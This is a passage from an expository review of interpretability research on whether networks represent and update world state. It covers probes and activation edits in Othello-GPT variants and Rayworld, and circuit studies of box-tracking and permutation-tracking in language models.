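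In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, copying the activations from the history, except those at the original information about the lock, reproduced 41% to 57% of the effect on the action but at most 19% of the effect on the answer. Copying the activations at the question itself reproduced up to 72% of the effect on the answer. The model therefore seems to work out much of the answer only when asked. A researcher who tested only the answer could miss the information that affects what the agent does.

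### Fixed attributes affect predictions too

A successful edit shows that a network uses a representation, but networks also use representations of things that stay fixed. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the example of a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, in which one neuron indicated whether the review was positive. When researchers held this neuron at 0, the network wrote negative continuations, and when they held it at 1, it wrote positive ones. The reviewer's overall opinion doesn't change from one character to the next, yet editing its representation changes the output. The same is true of the skill vector in Karvonen's chess networks.

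An edit to a state variable must therefore produce the consequences that follow from the new state under the world's rules, and change nothing else. In the D4 example, C3 must become illegal and B4, D6 and F4 legal, while C5 and E3 stay legal. Brodjian and colleagues score these requirements separately, with one measure for the squares whose legality should change and another for the whole prediction. An edit can do well on the first measure while making the rest of the prediction worse.

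Even an edit that meets this standard does not show that the represented quantity changes over time. Suppose each sequence described a complete Othello board and then listed White's legal moves, but no one played any of them. The board would be a fixed attribute of the sequence. A network trained on such sequences would still have to work out the legal moves from the board, and flipping D4 in its activations would change its predictions in the same way as in Othello-GPT.

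The edits show that Othello-GPT applies the rules for legal moves to a represented board. Separate evidence that the representation changes during a game comes from following the readout through games and comparing histories. An edit can provide evidence of change only if another event follows it.

### Edits and the next token

Suppose a network has read TN, so the lamp is on, and a researcher edits its activations to represent the lamp as off. The table shows what the network should then predict about the lamp after one more token.

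| Next token | It updates the edited value | It recomputes the state from the tokens | It treats the edited value as fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | off | on | off |
| T | on | off | off |

A network that updates the edited value will give the opposite output from one that recomputes the state, whichever token comes next. The researcher has to try both tokens to tell whether the network keeps the edited value fixed.

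A standard transformer may well recompute the state, because the edit changes the activations at only one position and the next position can also attend to all the earlier ones, which still contain the original information. If the researcher reruns the network on the longer sequence without repeating the edit, the edit can affect the result only through predicted tokens that were added to the input.

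Brodjian and colleagues observed this loss in their world of moving discs when they edited the activations to put one disc in a new place. On the same scale from −1 to +1, the next prediction scored +0.61, close to the edited world. One step later the score was −0.63, because the network had processed the original history again. The only trace of the edit was one predicted frame, which contradicted all the frames before it. The edit lasted when they also rewrote the earlier frames to match.

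The edits of Othello-GPT test only the next move after the edit. They support the claim that the transformer computes a board at each position and uses it there, but not the claim that it stores one board and updates it with every move. In a recurrent network, an edit to the state vector would affect everything that follows, because that vector is the network's only record of earlier inputs.

If an edit is lost, that isn't evidence that the edited quantity is fixed, either. A transformer can recompute a fixed attribute from its input as easily as a changing one, and Karvonen added the skill vector again at every character.

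A larger edit can persist as the model reads more input. Dai and Fan replaced the activations for the last eight to twelve items in a sequence with those from a sequence with a different count. They did this from an early layer upward and kept the replacements in place while the model read more items. For example, if they replaced a count of 20 with a count of 30 and five more items followed, a model that updated the copied count would answer 35. Three models gave exactly the answer expected from the copied count in 10 of 13, 9 of 20 and 7 of 18 cases. Replacements from a sequence with the same count had no effect. In the successful cases, later items changed the edited value as the update rule requires, which would not happen to a fixed attribute.

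The same method had a weaker effect when one of these models, Gemma 4, tracked objects that swapped places. The copied activations moved its answers towards the other history's locations in 28% to 59% of questions, compared with 13% to 39% for a sham edit. When the model could reason in writing before answering, it reread the text and undid the edit in 38 of 39 cases.

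## Training models on worlds with changed rules

Garg left flips out of the summary of the moves to estimate how well one can predict an Othello board without working them out. Brodjian and colleagues instead changed the game, training the same transformer on standard Othello and on three simpler versions, two of them without flips. They then applied the same probes and edits to all four networks. This is the most direct experiment on the main confound because it compares a game in which discs change colour with games in which they never do.

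### Four versions of Othello

The versions combine two changes to the rules of Othello. One turns flipping off, so a disc keeps the colour of the player who placed it. The other lets a player use any empty square next to one of their own discs, including diagonally, without having to outflank anything. With this "adjacent" placement and flipping left on, a move flips 0.27 discs on average, compared with 2.2 in standard Othello.

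Removing flips turns a disc's colour from a state variable into a fixed attribute. The colour still depends on who played on the square in that game if placement is adjacent, but only on the square if placement is standard. The diagram shows the board after Black opens with C4 and nothing flips.

```
    b c d e f
3   . . . . .
4   . B W B .
5   . . B W .
6   . . . . .
```

Neighbouring discs in a row or column have opposite colours, and discs on the same diagonal share a colour. Every legal move preserves this pattern. To outflank a disc, a player must place a new disc beside it, in line with another disc of their own colour. The line can't be a diagonal, because each diagonal has only one colour, so the new disc always extends an alternating row or column. Every game therefore fills in the same checkerboard, but the order of the moves varies.

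### Scores and editors

Brodjian and colleagues call their probe score Probe Skill. For a board, it is the fraction by which a probe reduces errors relative to always guessing each square's most common state. For numerical targets, it is R².

To test edits, they took 1,000 positions from each version, each after 20 moves, and flipped one disc. The original and edited boards have different legal moves, so each has its own correct prediction. Let d(orig) and d(edit) be the distances from the network's prediction after the edit to these two correct predictions. Then

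Edit Index = (d(orig) − d(edit)) / (d(orig) + d(edit)).

This is the scale from −1 (original board) to +1 (edited board) used earlier. It covers only the squares whose legality the flip changes, such as C3, B4, D6 and F4 in the earlier example with D4. Edit Fidelity covers the whole prediction:

Edit Fidelity = 1 − (error after the edit) / (error without the edit),

where both errors are relative to the correct prediction for the edited board. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than leaving the network alone, and negative values are worse. The researchers count an edit as successful if its index is at least +0.4 and its fidelity at least 0.25. At an index of +0.4, the prediction is more than twice as close to the edited board's as to the original's.

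They compared three editors. The linear edit uses a linear probe W z + b, where z is the activation vector:

z ← z + α W⁺ (s\* − (W z + b)).

Here s\* is the edited board, and the pseudoinverse W⁺ converts a desired change in the probe's output into the smallest change in the activations that produces it. The gradient edit is the original Othello-GPT method, which uses a nonlinear probe.

The third editor, the inverse map, is a probe in reverse. It is a small nonlinear network g that the researchers trained to predict activations from a board:

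z ← g(s\*).

The result replaces the residual stream vector at the latest position in one layer. This erases any information the old vector held about individual moves, except what the board implies. The researchers trained g only on boards and activations from ordinary games, never on the results of edits.

Baldwin (2024) had tried a simpler version in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*. Baldwin used the pseudoinverse of a linear probe to turn a board from one game into an activation vector, and wrote this vector into the network while it processed another game. The network's predictions still clearly separated legal from illegal moves on the substituted board.

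### Perfect probes and failed edits

The table gives the Probe Skill of linear probes and the Edit Index of each editor, at its best layer and strength.

| Version | Raw moves | Random network | Trained network | Linear edit | Gradient edit | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.792 | 0.577 | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, flips | 0.888 | 0.674 | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
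| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.988 | 0.581 | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

Without any edit, the index is between −0.93 and −0.98, so a value such as −0.95 means that the edit had almost no effect. All three editors succeed in standard Othello. Only the inverse map succeeds in the version with adjacent placement and flips. No editor succeeds in the two versions without flips, although those versions have the highest probe scores.

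The share of headroom that the trained network's probe recovers gives a better indication of whether edits will work. Measured against the raw moves, it is 88% in standard Othello. With adjacent placement and flips, it is

(0.947 − 0.888) / (1 − 0.888) = 53%,

and with adjacent placement and no flips it is zero. With standard placement and no flips, there is no headroom to recover. Four games are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern is what one would expect if the headroom measures what the network has to work out for itself.

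In Othello with adjacent placement and no flips, a linear probe scores as well when given the list of moves as when given the trained network's activations. Comparing trained networks only with random ones would have hidden this. Training raises the probe's score by 0.41 in that game and by 0.40 in standard Othello, which would suggest that the two networks learned equally much about their boards.

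These results come from one training run per version. Two shorter runs of each version gave similar results. The Edit Index of successful editors had a standard deviation of at most 0.034, but some failing edits with adjacent placement varied much more.

### What the checkerboard leaves out

Causal states explain the failure when placement is standard and there are no flips. The occupied squares and the player to move determine every possible continuation, so the causal state need not include colour separately. The labels "mine" and "theirs" also follow from a square's place on the checkerboard and whose turn it is. A linear probe can therefore score 1.000 by combining occupancy with the turn, even on an untrained network.

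The training games also don't determine which moves should be legal after someone edits the board. Suppose a network has learned that a player may use an empty square of their own checkerboard colour if the next two squares in some direction along its row or column are occupied. In real games, this rule allows the same moves as the outflanking rule. The two rules differ only after someone puts a disc of the wrong colour on the board, which never happens in training. A network that ignores such an edit could therefore still be right about every game it could have learned from.

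In adjacent placement without flips, a player's legal moves depend on which discs are theirs, so colour does affect the predictions and the same explanation doesn't work. Brodjian and colleagues suggest that simple rules leave more ways to predict well without representing the board. In this game, for example, a player's legal moves are the empty squares around those the player started with or has already chosen. Attention could collect the chosen squares directly from the earlier moves. An edit at the latest sequence position might then have little effect, because each disc's colour would still be available at the position of the move that placed it.

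One experiment offers partial support. The edit failed when the researchers used the inverse map only at the position where the disc had been placed, but using it both there and at the latest position raised the index from −0.03 to +0.40. The linear and gradient edits failed in every such combination.

### Edits that work under the right conditions

Further tests show that the inverse map can edit the game with adjacent placement and no flips, though not reliably. When the researchers trained the map only on positions after 20 moves, its index for single flips rose to +0.86. This map also worked at other even-numbered steps from 16 to 24, with an index between +0.44 and +0.86. The index was below −0.2 at odd-numbered steps, when the other player is about to move.

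They also swapped the colours of a black disc and a white disc, which keeps the number of each colour the same. The map trained on all steps then scored +0.88 when a legal game could produce the edited board and +0.65 when none could. In the second case, fidelity was only 0.08, so the edit spoiled much of the rest of the prediction.

The map trained at one step handles boards with a single flipped disc well, even though no legal game without flips can produce them, so impossible boards alone do not explain the failures. Disc counts may be part of the reason. After 20 moves without a forfeited turn, each player has 12 discs. A flip makes it 13 and 11, which could cause errors in a map that has learned to infer the turn from the counts. This would not affect a map trained at a single step, which always writes the same turn, or a swap, which leaves the counts unchanged.

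An edit can fail because the editor was badly fitted. Since discs in this game never change colour, the successful edits changed a fixed attribute.

### A layer where the board is enough

In standard Othello, the inverse map worked only after layers 4 and 5, with indices of +0.57 and +0.81 respectively. Baldwin's substitution also worked best after these two layers. As a check, Brodjian and colleagues used the inverse map to write the unedited board back into the network, which ideally changes nothing. The prediction stayed accurate only when they did this after layer 4 or 5.

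This is good evidence that the activations are not merely a record of the input. The new vector depends only on the board, so two histories that lead to the same board would give the same vector. The network can still predict the legal moves from this vector, and the earlier test with restricted attention showed that the last two layers hardly need the list of moves.

Memorisation doesn't explain the inverse map's success. Averaging the activations for the ten most similar boards in the training data gave an Edit Index of −0.09, compared with +0.81 for the inverse map.

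### Rayworld: positions that probes cannot steer

In the second environment, Rayworld, an observer looks into a walled area where two discs move in straight lines at constant speed for 40 frames. Each frame is a row of 128 light readings, one per ray. A reading gives the brightness of the nearest disc the ray hits, or 0 if it hits none. The readings don't give distance directly, but a more distant disc covers fewer rays. A disc's position is a state variable, because each new position is the previous one plus the velocity. Its velocity and brightness are fixed attributes.

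The researchers edit a position by moving one disc elsewhere in the area, so every edited state is possible. The table shows some of the versions they tried. In "blink", discs disappear for up to 12 frames at a time. In "smooth", a disc's brightness fades towards its edge, so even tiny movements change the readings.

| Version | Linear probe, raw frames | Linear probe, trained network | Linear edit | Gradient edit | Inverse map |
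|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 128 rays | 0.305 | 0.872 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |
| Blink, 128 rays | 0.216 | 0.907 | +0.02 | −0.09 | +0.51 |
| Smooth, 128 rays | 0.152 | 0.962 | −0.09 | −0.19 | +0.67 |
| 5 rays, larger discs | 0.277 | 0.850 | +0.14 | −0.10 | +0.81 |
| 5 rays, positions in categories | 0.522 | 0.926 | +0.51 | +0.60 | +0.91 |

Linear probes recover positions far more accurately from the trained network than from the frames, but edits based on probes fail whenever the target is a continuous position. A full-strength linear edit makes the probe output exactly the new position, yet the predicted frame barely changes. The network's predictions therefore don't depend on position in the form the probe reads.

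Blink is the most interesting version for tracking because the network has to infer where a hidden disc is. A nonlinear probe for the disc's position scores 0.979 on the trained network and 0.870 on a random one, the only large gap of this kind among the main Rayworld versions. Training made the position easier to read, but edits based on the probes still fail.

Brodjian and colleagues think the network predicts the next frame without ever forming a two-dimensional map of the discs. Its early layers seem to shift the recent frames, and its later layers refine the result into the next frame. When they fed each layer's activations directly into the network's output step, a rough version of the next frame appeared by layer 3 and most of the frame by layer 5. The inverse map starts to work at about the same depth, so it probably works by writing a partly finished picture of the next frame.

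A successful inverse map is weaker evidence that the network represents the state than a successful probe-based edit is. It shows that a researcher can control the network by specifying a state, but the map itself may compute part of the prediction from that state. In standard Othello, the linear edits also work, which makes the case for a represented board much stronger.

Probing for categories of position instead of continuous positions improves the gradient edit. The best categories group together all positions that light the same rays. With eight rays, they raised the edit's index from −0.07 to +0.59. An evenly spaced grid that ignored the rays raised it to between +0.35 and +0.39, although probes were much less accurate on the grid than on continuous positions. A version of Rayworld that presents each frame as one token, like an Othello move, gave the same pattern, so the form of the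 input doesn't explain the difference from Othello.

### Viewpoints the network cannot anticipate

The changing viewpoints described earlier made a map of the discs useful for prediction. Two arrangements of discs that look the same from one place usually look different from another, so they belong to different causal states when the network may have to predict the view from any place. Changing viewpoints made probe-based edits succeed with eight rays. The gain was smaller with 128 rays, where the linear and gradient edits reached only +0.20 and +0.14. Extra viewpoints don't help by themselves. When every frame combined the views of five fixed observers, a linear probe scored 0.979, but the edits still failed (+0.02 and −0.10). The network only ever had to predict those five views, so training didn't require it to represent what the discs would look like from elsewhere.

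### Making an edit last

The main experiments test only the prediction right after an edit. In Rayworld, an edit lasts longer only if the earlier frames agree with it, so Brodjian and colleagues rewrite them. They start from the edited state and run the discs' motion backwards to find where each disc would have been in each earlier frame. Then they work forwards from the first frame, which they leave unchanged. At each step, they write the new state into the network with the inverse map and use the network's prediction as the next frame. In their examples, the moved disc then stays on its new path for 15 more frames.

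This depends on Rayworld's motion being simple enough to run backwards exactly. An Othello board, by contrast, doesn't determine which moves led to it. The rewritten frames also drift from the correct ones, so errors could build up over longer sequences.

A recurrent network may not need a rewritten history, because its state vector carries an edit forward. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) trained a recurrent network with a state of 192 numbers on two colliding discs. After a single edit to a disc's velocity, confined to four dimensions, the network followed the intended new path for 12 steps without further input. Edits to positions failed tests that checked whether they changed only what they should. The comparison with Rayworld is uneven because Liu and Chen included altered trajectories in the network's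 training data.

Brodjian and colleagues point out that all their networks are transformers of the same design and depth, so some results may be specific to that architecture. They also couldn't make the environments equally difficult, and a harder environment may be less editable for reasons unrelated to how the network represents its state.

### Two kinds of game in one network

Researchers can also add a fixed attribute to Othello. Baldwin trained a network on games that each favoured one corner of the board. The player chose the legal square closest to that corner in 80% of moves and moved randomly in the rest. A linear probe identified the favoured corner with 99% accuracy, but a probe on a network trained on ordinary games reached 93%, since the board shows where the discs have gathered. Editing the network's representation of the favoured corner could change its top move, but never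 fully reversed its preference, and also disturbed its representation of the board.

In *MetaOthello*, the fixed attribute is the set of rules. Besides the pair of games with scrambled square names, the researchers trained networks on equal mixtures of standard Othello and a game with different rules. One such game, NoMidFlip, turns over only the two outermost discs of an outflanked line:

```
W B B B .     before White's move
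W W W W W     after it, standard Othello
W W B W W     after it, NoMidFlip
```

The same list of moves can therefore lead to two different boards. As long as both games allow the moves so far, a good prediction must account for both boards. The game being played stays fixed, but the evidence about it changes with each move.

The network represents the two boards along nearly the same directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. A probe trained on one game's boards also works nearly as well for editing the other game's boards as a probe trained on that other game. The directions differ most for the squares whose states are most likely to differ between the games.

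The estimate of which game is being played appears later. A probe for this estimate does no better in layers 1 to 4 than one that uses the raw moves, but is about 90% accurate in layers 5 to 8. When the researchers pushed the estimate towards NoMidFlip at layer 5, the network favoured moves that are legal in NoMidFlip, but the readout of the NoMidFlip board hardly changed. So they could edit the fixed attribute largely separately from the board.

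DelFlank, which differs more from standard Othello, removes outflanked discs instead of flipping them and uses adjacent placement. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal in standard Othello after ten moves. A longer sequence that is legal in both games therefore almost certainly comes from standard Othello, so the DelFlank board hardly matters for predicting it.

On such sequences, layer 5 probes read the standard board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only 67%. The moves fully determine both boards, so a stored list of moves would contain the information for both, but the board that matters for the network's predictions is much easier to read. The DelFlank probes were trained on typical DelFlank games, so new probes trained on these unusual sequences might do better. However, when the researchers pushed the network towards DelFlank at layer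 2, the same layer 5 probe's accuracy rose from 67% to 77%, so at least part of the lower accuracy comes from what the network computes rather than from the probe.

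## Circuit studies: carrying a state forward or recomputing it

An edit to a transformer's represented state is often lost at the next token, because later positions can recompute the state from the original input. So even if the state can be read out correctly at every position, the network may be either carrying it forward or recomputing it each time. Researchers distinguish the two by tracing which positions and layers supply the information.

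### Running out of layers

A network carries a state forward by computing s(t) from s(t−1) and the latest token. In a transformer, s(t−1) is stored at the previous position in some layer, and attention can use it at the current position only in the next layer. Mozer and colleagues point out that the state therefore moves at least one layer deeper with every update, until no layers are left. If the lamp's first update takes place in layer 1, the eighth takes place in layer 8, and an eight-layer network cannot make a ninth update.

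A state in a deep layer is also hard to use at later words. In an example from Mozer and colleagues, Fred takes a day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. A model may identify the meaning as "river bank" only in its deeper layers. The shallow layers at later words cannot read that result, so the model may use the more common meaning and answer that Fred will probably find a cash machine there.

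Rebuilding the state can take far fewer layers, because the network doesn't have to apply the updates in order. For the lamp, one layer can work out whether each pair of tokens flips the lamp, and later layers can combine the pairs:

```
tokens     T  N    N  T    T  T    N  T
layer 1    flip    flip    keep    flip
layer 2        keep            flip
layer 3                flip
```

The lamp started off, so it is now on. Eight tokens take three layers, and a thousand take ten.

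Some states are harder to recompute than others. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) use a light switch that works like the lamp as an easy case, which circuits of fixed depth can solve for sequences of any length. Tracking five objects through a series of rearrangements is hard. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this for sequences of every length. They prove that the same holds for tracking a chess game in which each move is written as a starting square and a target square.

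These limits concern sequences of unlimited length and do not explain every failure on short ones. Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, gave the language model Qwen3.8-27B two rearrangements of five items. Without visible reasoning, it got 3 of 100 cases right and typically gave the latest rearrangement as the new state. When it wrote out intermediate steps, it got 96 right. Two updates are too few to exhaust the model's layers, so depth alone cannot explain the failure. Writing helps because it turns a deep layer's result into new input that shallow layers can use, so a model can carry a state forward in its text. With written reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each solved all five test documents in which people swap rooms 1,000 times.

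### Objects in boxes

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked for a state carried forward inside ordinary language models. Each text lists the contents of seven boxes, then describes up to twelve operations that add an object to a box, remove one or move one to another box. It ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". Most of the results come from CodeLlama-13B, with further tests on Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-2B.

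If a model updated its record of all the boxes as it read, its final activations should contain the location of every object, whichever box the question is about. The researchers trained linear probes on the residual stream at the final "the", one for each of 100 possible objects, and scored them only on objects that the text mentions.

| Probe | What it predicts about an object | Accuracy | Chance |
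|---|---|---|---|
| Global | which box it is in, if any | below 0.3 | about 0.12 |
| Local | whether it is in the box in question | about 0.9 | about 0.5 |

They conclude that the model gathers the relevant information about one box once the question is clear, rather than building up a record of the whole world.

The accuracies exaggerate the contrast, because the local probe has an easier task. An object is in at most one of the seven boxes, so if the questions covered all boxes equally, always answering "no" would be right at least 6/7 = 86% of the time. Recall and precision are better evidence. At the final "the", the local probe found 63% of the objects in the box, and 57% of the objects it predicted were really there. Probes trained at the box number in each operation, to predict what that box contained at that point, found only 29% of the objects, and only 13% of their predictions were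 correct. A box's contents are therefore much easier to read linearly once the question arrives, though the probe still makes many errors.

The model seems to process the operations in parallel at the final token, rather than one after another in successive layers. Probes for the box's earlier contents and probes for its final contents did best at around the same layers. If the model applied the operations in sequence, probes for the earlier contents should have done best in earlier layers.

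To find out how an object that someone puts into a box reaches the answer, the researchers replaced the outputs of individual attention heads with outputs from a text about other objects. They identified four groups of heads:

1. At the box number in the "put" sentence, heads collect the position of the object in the text.
2. At the box number in the question, heads attend to the earlier mention of the same box and retrieve that position.
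3. At the final "the", heads retrieve the position from the box number in the question.
4. In later layers, heads use the position to find the object's name and make it more likely as the next word.

None of these steps requires the model to have stored the box's full contents before the question.

These results call for some caution because the models did poorly on the task in the form used for probing. After one operation on a box, CodeLlama listed the box's exact contents in only 12.6% of cases, not counting empty boxes. Llama-3.1-70B got between 26% and 56% right, depending on the number of operations. It reached 91% after one operation when the prompt included two worked examples, but the probing experiments used none. A model that tracks boxes more reliably might do so differently. This is less of a concern for the comparison of layers, which used only texts that the model answered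 correctly.

### A removal that affects the wrong box

Tang and colleagues studied removal by comparing how highly the model ranked an object as the next word with and without a sentence that removes the object. The sentence lowered the object's rank even when it removed the object from a different box than the one in question.

They then trained probes to classify each object-box pair as nonexistent, existing or removed. The signal for "removed" was present at both the object's name and the box number in the "remove" sentence. Erasing it at the name made the model list the object again, but erasing it at the box number did not. The model therefore uses a signal that marks an object as removed without specifying the box. Probes find this event marker in the sentence that describes the removal but do not find it accumulated in later sentences, and the model uses it when it answers the question.

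In the original texts, no two objects have the same name, so a tag that applies to all boxes causes no errors. But suppose Box 0 contains a pill and Box 3 contains a jar and a pill. The pill is then removed from Box 0, and the question is about Box 3.

| Step | Model that updates each box | Model that uses a global tag |
|---|---|---|
| Initial description | Box 0: pill; Box 3: jar, pill | no tags |
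| Pill removed from Box 0 | Box 0: empty; Box 3: jar, pill | "pill" tagged as removed |
| Question about Box 3 | reads the contents of Box 3 | finds jar and pill, suppresses pill |
| Answer | jar and pill | jar |

The researchers wrote 300 texts of this kind and 300 of each of two other kinds. The table shows the share of texts in which the model wrongly left out the object.

| Text | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
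|---|---|---|
| Removes an object from a box that does not contain it | 84% | 49% |
| Removes one of two objects with the same name | 56% | 27% |
| Removes an object, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag in a single layer restored the missing object in 59% to 74% of the failures in the first two rows, which is good evidence that the tag caused those failures. In the third row, it restored the object in only 24% of CodeLlama's failures. The texts in that row also require the model to track the order of the operations, which a tag alone doesn't encode. Llama almost never failed on these texts, so it must have some way of tracking the order.

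The first row amounts to a matched-history test. Removing a hat from a box without one changes nothing, so adding a sentence that describes this removal should not affect the answer about the box that does contain the hat, but it usually changes CodeLlama's answer.

### Combining updates in blocks

Models trained specifically to track a state can behave differently. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on a million sequences of 100 actions. Each action rearranged three objects in one version of the task and five in the other. The models had to output the current arrangement after every action.

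The researchers worked out, for each of four algorithms, how much a linear probe should be able to read after layer l if the sequence has T actions.

| Algorithm | What the layers do | Share of states readable after layer l |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | apply one more action per layer | l/T |
| Parallel | compute every state in a fixed number of layers | all, after that number |
| Associative | combine blocks of actions, doubling their length each time | 2ˡ/T |
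| Parity-associative | compute parity first, then the rest in blocks | parity early, full state as in the associative case |

The associative algorithm works like the lamp diagram. If h(t, l) is the combined effect of the last 2ˡ actions up to position t, then

h(t, l) = h(t − 2ˡ⁻¹, l − 1) · h(t, l − 1),

where the dot means "followed by". The arrangement after eight actions thus comes from the arrangement after four, followed by the combined effect of actions five to eight. That combined effect isn't a state. Like "flip" and "keep" for the lamp, it specifies how any arrangement would change. The network therefore doesn't compute the eighth state from the seventh, but it doesn't ignore earlier states either.

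To test the algorithms, the researchers took pairs of sequences that differed only in the first action. They ran the model on the second sequence and, at one layer, restored the activations from the first sequence for the first k positions. If this brings back the first sequence's answer, those positions must still contain the information about the first action. The number of positions they had to restore grew exponentially with depth, as expected if each layer doubles the length of the blocks. The share of states that probes could read also grew roughly exponentially with depth. They found no evidence for the sequential or the fully parallel algorithm, though they note that such patterns are necessary for an algorithm but don't prove that the model uses it.

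Some models followed the associative pattern and others the parity-associative one. Any rearrangement is a series of swaps, and its parity is odd if the number of swaps is odd. Parity therefore behaves like the lamp, with each odd action toggling it. In one parity-associative model for three objects, an early attention head attended significantly more to odd actions than to even ones at 90% of the sequence lengths tested. In an associative model of the same task, no head did so at more than 3% of the lengths.

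The algorithm a model learns affects how well it handles longer sequences. In one experiment, the researchers increased the sequence length in stages. After training on 25 actions, only the models that had learned the associative algorithm could already handle 50. The order of the training data alone sometimes determined which algorithm a model learned.

Tang and colleagues suggest that their models behave differently because the operations on boxes name the objects, so a model can look for the answer in the text. An action such as "move the first object to fourth place" doesn't reveal which object is first. The training also differs, since Li, Guo and Andreas's models had to output a state at every position, and a language model reading about boxes needs the contents of a box only when the text depends on them. (The earlier beaker results for BART and T5 do not settle the matter, because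 their encoders can use later instructions at earlier words.)

Even a network with room to carry a state forward may not do so. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied a small transformer that produces six activation vectors as intermediate "thoughts" before it answers, instead of reasoning in words. Its task was to apply the rule

s(t) = s(t−1) × x(t) + 1 (mod 50)

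several times, where "mod 50" means the remainder after division by 50. With two or three updates, the intermediate states were readable from the activations. With four or more, usually only the last one or two were.

Liang and Pan attribute this to updates that erase the past. If x(t) is 0, the new state is 1 whatever the old one was. If x(t) is 10, the new state depends only on the old state's remainder after division by 5. The network can therefore often ignore the early steps. When they replaced 50 with a prime number, every update except multiplication by 0 preserved all the information about the old state. Accuracy fell, and the intermediate states became difficult or impossible to read. The two-button lamp and the toggled lamp differ in the same way.

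### Local rules in Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT has too few layers to work out the flips one move at a time, so one proposal is that it applies many local rules in parallel, each often but not always right.

The research note *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces one such rule, which involves A4, B4, C4 and D4, four squares in a line from the edge of the board towards the centre. If a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a neuron in the second layer shifts the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is a reasonable guess because a move at the edge often flips the discs next to it.

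The network uses earlier moves in the game to determine whether B4 is occupied. If someone has played B4, three attention heads in the first layer carry that information to the position of the A4 move. Without that information, another neuron becomes active and keeps the rule's neuron off. This step does not require a board state already computed at the previous position.

The rule can be wrong, because a move on A4 may flip discs in another direction. In 13 of the 50 games examined, B4 or C4 did not belong to the player who had just played A4. In six of these games, one of the two squares was empty and the neuron stayed off. In the other seven, both were occupied, so the neuron was active and pushed at least one square towards the wrong colour. Later computation corrected the error by the fifth layer in all seven. In the one case measured in detail, the rule accounted for 20–25% of the change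 in the network's representation of C4. The note conjectures that the network computes the board state using a very large number of such rules.

The network also seems to reuse parts of earlier boards. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) proposes that attention copies each disc's colour from earlier positions, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. Most heads attend either to the current player's moves or to the opponent's, so they can convert between "mine" and "theirs" as they copy. In one example, the network had the wrong colour for D3 at move 18. At move 19, attention to move 16, which had flipped the disc, corrected the colour. A simplified version of this mechanism matched the readout after the real attention layers for 81.8% of occupied squares.

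This would combine carrying the state forward with recomputing it. Each layer can use boards from many earlier moves, but only as far as the layers below it have computed them. It can't use the finished board from the previous move, because that exists only in deeper layers.

Maar's results are less favourable to the idea that single neurons carry out flips by simple rules. Maar listed the neurons that seemed to respond to particular flips, then replaced the activations of all the others with their averages. This reproduced the network's flips no better than replacing every neuron's activation, except in later layers, where many neurons were left unchanged. Maar calls the evidence against the local-rules account mild because the test covered only one kind of rule and the code may have contained an error.

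In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search for such neurons. They trained a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions, to predict each neuron's activation from the board, the latest move and the discs just flipped. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer, a tree at most four questions deep explained more than 70% of the variation in activation. Many of these neurons respond to a pattern that makes a certain move legal, such as a diagonal line of the opponent's discs with the player's own disc at the far end.

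The researchers then switched off the neurons for one pattern. Excluding squares near the centre, the probability of a move fell by an average of 0.062 in positions where that pattern made the move legal, and by 0.031 where a different pattern did. It fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the first group and 0.76% of the second. The neurons therefore contribute to the predictions their rules describe, but in most cases the network still gave the move a substantial probability without them.

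This is better evidence about how Othello-GPT uses the board state than about how the model computes that state. Rule-based neurons are most common in the sixth and seventh layers, where the network computes legal moves, and the decision trees receive the true board as input. Singh and colleagues describe the earlier layers as building a more distributed representation.

A network that uses local rules can still represent the board. Even a short program for updating an Othello board would become many local checks if a network had to run all its steps in parallel. The network represents the board if the results of its checks combine into a board state that the rest of the network uses, and the successful edits show that they do.

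### Whether a rebuilt state counts

The colour of an Othello disc is a state variable of the game, regardless of what a network does. Researchers disagree about whether a network that recomputes the colour from the moves represents it as a state variable.

On one view, a value that the network recomputes can still count as a state variable if its representation passes the update, matched-history and use tests, since none of them depends on how the network arrives at the value. Requiring the network to carry the value from each position to the next would exclude Othello-GPT, even though its board is readable throughout the game and affects its moves. On this view, CodeLlama may rebuild the contents of the boxes, and its problem is that it does so incorrectly.

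The other answer is that representing a state requires maintaining it, which Mozer and colleagues distinguish from looking up past tokens. One argument for this view is that a model that stores only a tag on "pill" has no record, between questions, of what Box 3 contains, so it would have to work out the contents before it could notice that a later sentence contradicts them. Another is that updating a maintained state requires only the previous value and the latest event, while rebuilding it draws on a growing history and, for some states, needs more layers as that history gets longer.

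But a maintained state can preserve mistakes. Lee built a system in which a small language model reads each event and a separate program keeps the state. In one test, the model misread event 278 out of 43,687, and the state was wrong at all 43,410 positions from there to the end. A network that recomputes the state from the history can recover from such an error, as Othello-GPT did with the disc on D3.

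Whether a network carries a state forward or recomputes it matters less when it recomputes the state at every token. Othello-GPT has to predict a move after each move, so researchers can read its board at any point in the game. In CodeLlama, the contents of a box become reasonably readable only at the end of a question about that box. Someone monitoring the model's representation of the boxes as it reads would find little before then, even when its final answer is correct.
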